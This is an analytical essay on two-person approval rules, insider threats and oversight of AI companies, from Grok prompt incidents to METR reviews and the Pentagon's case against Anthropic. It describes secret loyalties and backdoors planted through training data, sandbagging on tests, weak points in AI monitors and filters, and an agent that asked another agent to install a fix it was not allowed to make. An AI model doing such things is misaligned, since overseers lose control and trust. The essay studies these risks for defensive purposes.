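Another participant pointed out that cloud companies design their hardware so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The critic doubted that this would stop people who had physical access to the machine and their managers' support.

The hardware question is difficult to settle from outside, but the critic seems to have been right about the wording. He did not consider the choice reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. Anthropic's risk report three months later kept the disputed definition.

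The dispute also shows that a company can rely on a two-person rule that another company carries out. Anthropic can require a cloud provider to have a second employee approve access, but the provider's leaders appoint both employees and can give them the same order.

### The policy since July 2026

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It describes what a developer should be able to argue about its models, whereas earlier versions listed the controls that each level of capability would need.

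Its strictest recommendations apply once AI can replace a company's researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer should then have a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require internal restrictions or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". That goes much further than the 2025 standard, which did not cover an engineer who could request the weights.

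But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic makes firmer promises in two situations. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument along these lines and delay development if necessary. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them.

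Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Logs can cover far more activity than human approvers can. But they reveal an action only after it has happened, which is of limited use once someone has copied the weights. Somebody also still has to decide how to respond to an alert.

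### Other developers and the European code

In June 2024, OpenAI described a system much like Anthropic's. Access to storage containing its model weights needs approval from more than one party, and the permission is temporary.

Other companies' published frameworks gave less detail about who must approve what. Google DeepMind's, revised in September 2025, tied security to a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, on which the third level is meant to stop most insider threats as well as organized cybercriminals. The framework called for higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, if a model reached the highest risk category, access would be limited to a small number of experts, and Meta would protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI, the company founded by Elon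 Musk that makes the Grok models, said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Neither Meta's nor xAI's standard required a second approver.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about insiders. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must say which attackers they intend to protect against, and must include insiders. The suggested measures include background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, strict limits on access, and regular reviews of who has it. Signatories may use other measures that protect equally well. The code also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself or sabotage its developer as a kind of insider.

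Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Even among signatories, a promise to guard against "insiders" can differ greatly in scope, depending on whether it includes people who can already access the weights.

### Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 involved Grok's system prompt, which should be the easiest thing to review. Musk also owns the social network X, where Grok publicly replies to users' posts.

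In February, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help, and that Musk had not been involved. The employee, he said, had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because the company let users see its prompts.

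Openness worked in this case to the extent that users found the change and xAI reversed it, but they found it only after it had gone live. Babuschkin blamed the employee's background, but it mattered more that one employee could change the instructions of a product with millions of users without anyone else's approval.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's earnings. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said had been "circumvented".

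The statement did not name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review, which makes the incident hard to learn from. A junior engineer who found a technical gap would call for a different remedy than a manager who told a colleague to skip the review. In either case, an employee could evidently avoid the review.

xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
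- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

xAI kept the first promise quickly, at least in part, by publishing prompts within days. Outsiders can't judge the second in the same way, because a public file shows what changed but not who approved it inside the company.

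Grok failed again less than two months later. On 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The public could learn more than it would have in February, because the GitHub page showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that the company then deleted the line.

But xAI blamed an update to other code, late on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Someone reading only the published prompt would not have known everything Grok had been told, and neither would a colleague who approved the update after reading only the lines that changed. A reviewer therefore needs to see all the instructions that reach the model and some of the answers they produce.

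The faulty update was live for 16 hours. If the monitoring team was in place by then, it was too slow to prevent a great deal of public harm. The February and May changes were each made by one person without approval, but xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorized. It looks more like a mistake that a second person could have approved in good faith, so a stricter rule about permission might not have stopped it.

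### When AI writes the code

Code review depends on people writing code slowly enough for others to read it, which is no longer the case at Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review them. At the same reading speed, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would now need eight hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up.

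Anthropic has responded by letting Claude do much of the reviewing. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief of information security, describes the arrangement in an undated 2026 article, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, and calls the results an improvement on human review alone. Several AI agents, each with a narrow task such as looking for one kind of flaw, read every proposed change. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical parts, some of which always need a person's approval. Elsewhere AI can approve a change, and people later check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Teams may approve the security plan for their own project if Claude rates the risk as low.

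There is a good case for AI review. People miss a lot, and an AI reviewer does not get tired or rush. Skilled engineers wrote and let through the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's claude.ai website. Anthropic looked back at those bugs and found that an automated review would have caught about a third of them before release.

By the same figure, the AI reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. All of the bugs were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would try to make a harmful change look ordinary.

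Clinton argues that separate agents "do not share biases and blindspots", and that if one is compromised, others can catch the problem. Separate agents help when an attacker has misled only one of them, or when one overlooks something. But if they all run on the same model, they have had the same training and may all miss whatever it taught the model to overlook. The code's author may miss the same things.

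Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss 1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot in the model they share, both miss about 5.3%, and adding more copies of the same model can't bring this below 5%. A person, or a reviewer built on another company's model, could do better by making different mistakes, even without being more accurate overall.

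An AI author also makes it less clear who the two parties are. If an engineer tells Claude what to build and then approves the result, only one person has agreed to the change. Claude may refuse a plainly harmful request, but otherwise it is meant to follow instructions, so it is closer to the engineer's tool than to an independent colleague. A rule against lone insiders needs a second person who did not direct the work, or an AI reviewer whose instructions the engineer cannot change. The company still trains and instructs that AI reviewer, and can replace it more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

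Human approval can also become a formality. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually asks for approval before running a command that the user has not already allowed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Almost every command is harmless, so people stop expecting trouble. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A bank clerk who approves hundreds of genuine payments a week faces the same problem, but has fewer requests to read.

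Anthropic had a second AI system monitor Claude Code for harmful actions. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor examined at least a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands. In one test, it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 alerts a week, and another model filtered out common false alarms. A researcher read summaries of the remaining alerts and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the monitor nor employees had found any real action that would significantly contribute to the dangers Anthropic was looking for. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had not run a similar test on the filter, and the researcher would never have seen a dangerous case that the filter wrongly discarded.

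Clinton describes one occasion when a human check did work. Anthropic had an agent that investigated faults and could suggest repairs but not install them. After its underlying model was upgraded, the agent, on its own initiative, messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to make the fix. The change needed a person's approval, and the reviewer stopped it. The agent was apparently trying to do its job, but it had got round a separation of duties by asking another agent for help, as a dishonest clerk might ask a colleague. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what an agent can reach, including other agents, and should not depend on its instructions. Anthropic now logs messages between agents and treats the agents as a new type of insider threat.

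## When an AI company's leaders want the change, 2023 to 2026

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants its next model to obey the chief executive's office above everyone else, and to keep quiet about it. The company requires two-party approval for every change to its training data. The order could go through like this:

1. The chief executive tells the head of training that the company needs a way to direct its models in an emergency, and that the details are confidential.
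2. An engineer writes several thousand example conversations in which the model follows such instructions without mentioning them. The engineer logs in with a security key and gives the reason as "emergency controls, approved by the chief executive".
3. A second engineer compares the examples with the stated reason. They match, and the head of training confirms the order, so the second engineer approves.
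4. The software verifies both approvals and trains the model.
5. Testers find nothing wrong, because none of their tests includes an instruction from that office. The release team confirms that the tested model is the one going out.
6. The log records every step accurately. The security staff who read it report to the chief executive.

The approval system has worked as designed by confirming that the proper people authorized the change. At xAI, employees changed Grok's instructions without approval, so a stricter version of the system might have stopped them. It would not stop this order unless a staff member refused, and even then the head of training could find another reviewer.

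A careful chief executive could also divide the work. If one team writes the examples, another writes the code that mixes them into the training data, and another trains the model, each team may see only a harmless-looking task. Segregation of duties makes sabotage harder for one employee, but it can help someone in charge of all the teams hide the purpose from them.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

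A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, whose directors controlled the business that made ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to that business but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chair of the board and resigned the same day.

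On paper this was a strong check. The directors could dismiss Altman without investors' permission, and he could not dismiss them. But by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

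The directors had barely explained their decision, which made it hard to support them. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. In March 2024, a law firm's review concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

One can see Altman's return as a chief executive escaping a legitimate check, or as employees and an investor correcting a bad decision. Either way, the directors could dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. A board that expects to dismiss a chief executive probably needs to explain its decision to employees quickly and have a successor they would follow.

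### Three ways AI could help a leader take power

OpenAI's employees could force the board to back down because the company needed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could take this kind of power away from employees, civil servants and soldiers. If AI becomes better than top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, they think a very small group, or even one person, could use it to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

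They describe three conditions that would make this easier. AI workers might be *singularly loyal*, openly obeying one person or a small group. They might have a *secret loyalty*, serving someone while appearing to serve everyone. Or a few people might have *exclusive access* to AI much more capable than anyone else's. A company's leaders are better placed than its employees to bring about any of these.

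| Condition | What an employee would have to do | What a chief executive could do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Persuade the company to build AI that obeys the employee | Argue that AI workers should follow management's instructions, as human workers do |
| Secret loyalty | Hide the work from colleagues who review and test the model | Order AI systems to do the work, and decide who reviews it |
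| Exclusive access | Steal a model, or misuse one that others monitor | Demand an unrestricted, unmonitored model to save time or reduce legal risk |

Singular loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would slow the work. The AI will then obey an order to give the next model a secret loyalty, if no law forbids it. In another scenario, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which the robots should obey if the two conflict.

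A secretly loyal model would pursue its master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for, whereas an ordinary back door makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take a lot of people. If AI does that work, few people need to know. The first secretly loyal model could then help to build the same loyalty into its successors, until a government or an army was using a secretly loyal model.

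Exclusive access could make the other two conditions easier to meet. A chief executive with the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors who have only weaker tools. Leaders could also conceal how capable their AI is, for instance by having it deliberately do badly on tests.

All this depends on AI well beyond what existed in early 2025. Davidson and colleagues argue that such AI would give leaders the opportunity to take such power, but they make no claim about how many would want it. Some of their proposed countermeasures are familiar, such as dividing model development among teams and having several people review all the code, though they accept that two people could still conspire to write and approve the code for a secret loyalty. They also want a team that tests the defences by trying to insert a secret loyalty, and security that holds against senior executives.

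A determined leader could dismantle many of these measures. Davidson and colleagues reply that some can't be removed without another party's agreement, and that removing others would provoke resistance. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing. This second reply seems better. A rule that a chief executive could abolish in a month may still matter if they would have to explain why they abolished it.

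### The need for many hands

People who seize power have always needed help. Generals need soldiers, and even dictators rely on officials and workers. Any of these helpers can refuse, delay or warn others. This is often called the "many hands" argument, and it offers some reassurance about companies whose formal checks are weak.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order. Nixon got the dismissal, but the resignations caused such an outcry that he had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year. The refusals mattered mainly because they warned Congress and the public, who could act on the warning.

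A secret plan is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose it needs 50 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and telling an outsider. The chance that nobody does so is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). If AI takes over most of the work and the plan needs only five employees, that chance rises to 77%. In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, since one refusal can encourage others. A leader can also choose the five most loyal employees.

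Having many AI workers doesn't by itself restore the 45 missing chances of refusal. Copies of one model will probably all react to a request in much the same way, like AI code reviewers that share a blind spot. A copy also doesn't lose its colleagues' respect, talk to a journalist, or resign.

Companies have not yet replaced most of their staff with AI. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, but people still decided what it should build. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI can do all the work, and that employees keep some influence over decisions. Companies would then be paying people partly for their ability to object, which a company under pressure from faster competitors might regard as an unnecessary expense.

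The argument also assumes that the people involved will oppose the leader when necessary. At OpenAI, staff backed the chief executive against the board, and at WorldCom most of the accountants obeyed. Involving many people makes it more likely that someone will object to an outrageous order, but it protects much less against a leader whom the staff admire or fear.

### Claude's instructions to refuse Anthropic

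In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI, Claude, which it uses in training to explain how Claude should behave and why. The constitution argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and that soldiers, officials and employees have helped to prevent them by refusing to take part. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in the same way, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

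To judge whether someone is seeking power legitimately, Claude should consider how they are gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Fraud, coercion and secrecy count against them. Claude has to judge most cases individually, but it must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

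In the hypothetical case at the start of this section, Claude might therefore refuse to write the example conversations, and it would have good reason to, since the order gives one office hidden control over a widely used model. But the chief executive could describe the work as a routine emergency measure, or give Claude only one piece of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually know less than people about the circumstances of a request and are easier to fool. Claude may see only the files it has been given, while an engineer can ask coworkers about the request.

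A leader can also keep trying. Suppose a model refuses an improper request 95% of the time, and each new wording gives it another independent chance to agree. After 50 attempts, the chance that it has refused every time is only about 8%. With 50 employees who each had a 5% chance of refusing, the leader needed every one of them to comply. With one model, the leader needs it to comply once. (A well-trained model may refuse much more consistently than this, and monitoring might catch someone making 50 attempts.)

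The bigger weakness is that Anthropic can retrain Claude. Claude is less independent than an employee when judged by the three questions about appointment, replacement and control of the rule, because Anthropic makes it, can replace it and writes the constitution. Anthropic also asks Claude not to lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown, though Claude may object openly and decline to take part. If Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official decision-making, Claude should stop helping, but the same limits apply.

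Anthropic has a serious reason for this, which is that training is imperfect and nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model's values are good. A model that resists correction whenever it distrusts its makers would be dangerous if its judgement were bad, and its makers could not fix it. But an approver who doesn't resist being replaced can do little to restrain whoever orders the replacement. Making Claude more independent of Anthropic would make it a better check on the company's leaders, but also more dangerous if its training had gone wrong.

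Claude's refusal is still an obstacle, because a leader would have to order new training, find a model without the same limits, or deceive Claude to get round it. Retraining takes computing power and normally involves staff, who may ask what it is for. The constitution is also public, so outsiders can compare it with how the released model behaves. They cannot do this with models that Anthropic keeps to itself, and the constitution covers only general-access models, not some that Anthropic trains for special purposes.

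A person who refuses to take part in wrongdoing can also tell others what they were asked to do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic asks Claude, at least for now, to largely rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and false accusations could do real harm. Claude's refusal may therefore leave only a log, which the company controls. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent its official processes from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it aims to strengthen them in ways that outsiders can trust.

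### What outsiders can see and what they can block

An outside approver would need to know about a change before it happened and be able to stop it. The outsiders who deal with AI companies can rarely do both.

| Outsider | What they can usually see | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes the audit a condition |
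| Regulator | What the law requires the company to disclose | Sales or releases, where the law allows it |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring | Almost any unlawful act, once someone sues |
| Customer | How the product behaves | The customer's own purchases |
| Whistleblower | One part of the company, from inside | Nothing alone, but can alert people who have power |

Regulators come closest to outside approvers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. This power is less effective against a model that a chief executive uses only inside the company. American state officials have also restrained an AI company's leaders, though over its ownership rather than its models. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended its nonprofit's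 control of the business, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court.

Whistleblowers have the least protection, even though they often see the most. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In Tirole's terms, a company that can take away an employee's shares can make honest reporting very expensive. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but if AI does most of the work, there may be no employee who knows about a risk to report.

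Whether an audit works can depend on what the auditor has access to. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. In the hypothetical case, an auditor who could search the training data for instructions from the chief executive's office might find the examples in an afternoon, but one who could only chat with the finished model would have to guess what to ask.

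### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using or selling the models.

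Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes. In it, the company claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which is relevant to secret loyalties. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the overall risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

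Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. They based the review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

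Anthropic therefore had a veto over METR's criticism, whereas a two-person rule would have given METR a veto over Anthropic's models. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a critical review, but that is weak evidence of what a company would do if a reviewer found something its leaders badly wanted to hide. A reviewer who sees only the company's own report is also unlikely to find such a thing.

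METR had better terms for two reviews it published on 5 November. Anthropic shared extensive private data and could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other AI developers progress faster.

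In the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. An outside reviewer can help by making a convenient decision embarrassing, but cannot change the decision.

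### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A large customer has more power than a reviewer, because it can stop paying. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, wanted Anthropic to relax contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

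Most of the controls in earlier sections guard against a possible threat from one employee, but here the department saw its whole supplier, Anthropic, as the threat. A two-person rule inside Anthropic could not have resolved the department's complaint, because Anthropic's leaders had chosen the restrictions themselves.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as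 supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought this was enough for the Pentagon to conclude that Claude might be unreliable in military operations.

The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The 2018 law behind the designation uses words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate" to define a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that a supplier's motive was irrelevant, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.) Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

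A customer has a good argument for ignoring a supplier's motives. An army that relies on a model needs to know whether it will work in battle, where a well-meant refusal can be as harmful as a malicious one. The customer also can't easily check whether a supplier has given its model a secret loyalty, so it may reasonably worry about any supplier that can change the model's behaviour. But the same reasoning could apply to almost every AI company. Anthropic's lawyer argued for a narrower remedy, saying the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

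The dispute also tests Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that AI companies use contracts to limit what governments may do with AI, partly because a government cannot change those terms by itself. The department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and buy from someone else. Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several companies, so that one secretly loyal model cannot control everything. This is sensible, but it makes each supplier's refusal less effective, since every company that can do the job would have to refuse.

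The majority held that the president and the secretary, rather than a military supplier, must decide how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. The weakness of this argument is that a supplier's refusal may matter most when a president is trying to escape the voters' control.

The case was still unresolved in November. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that ruling still stood. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost.

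### What outside vetoes would cost

Courts are about as independent of an AI company as any institution can be, but they are slow. Anthropic filed its challenge in Washington on 9 March, and although the court agreed to expedite the case, the decision took more than six months. The court had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, despite Anthropic's evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

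Delays may set a company back further as AI speeds up research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. If that happened, a company that waited four months for an outsider's approval could lose its lead. This is a strong reason to apply the same rule to competitors and to require approval only for the few changes that could do great and lasting harm, but a weaker reason to have no outside approver, because fast progress also gives a company's leaders more to gain by acting before anyone notices.

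Outside auditors can also leak confidential material. To look for a secret loyalty properly, an auditor needs access to the training data, the code and the inner workings of the model, which competitors and foreign spies also want. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because of this worry, although a company can give the same reason to hide embarrassing facts. Davidson and colleagues suggest that auditors could question an AI system that can read the confidential material but cannot reveal it. The auditor would then have to trust that AI system, and therefore whoever built it.

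An outside approver may not stay independent. An auditor whom the company chooses has a reason to be lenient. A regulator may come to depend on the companies for expertise, or may use its veto for purposes unrelated to safety. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticizing it. An official with a veto over every new model would have many more opportunities to punish a company for criticism.

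Stronger government control also creates a risk that government leaders could use AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. They are particularly wary of a single national AI project, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI to check its work, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Such a project might also reduce reckless competition and better protect the models from theft. They advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

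An outsider who can only refuse is therefore less of a risk than one who can also give orders. A regulator that can stop a company from releasing a model cannot use that power to have a secretly loyal model built, at least not without the company's help. An official who runs the only AI project can order one, so would need the same kind of outside check as the chief executive.
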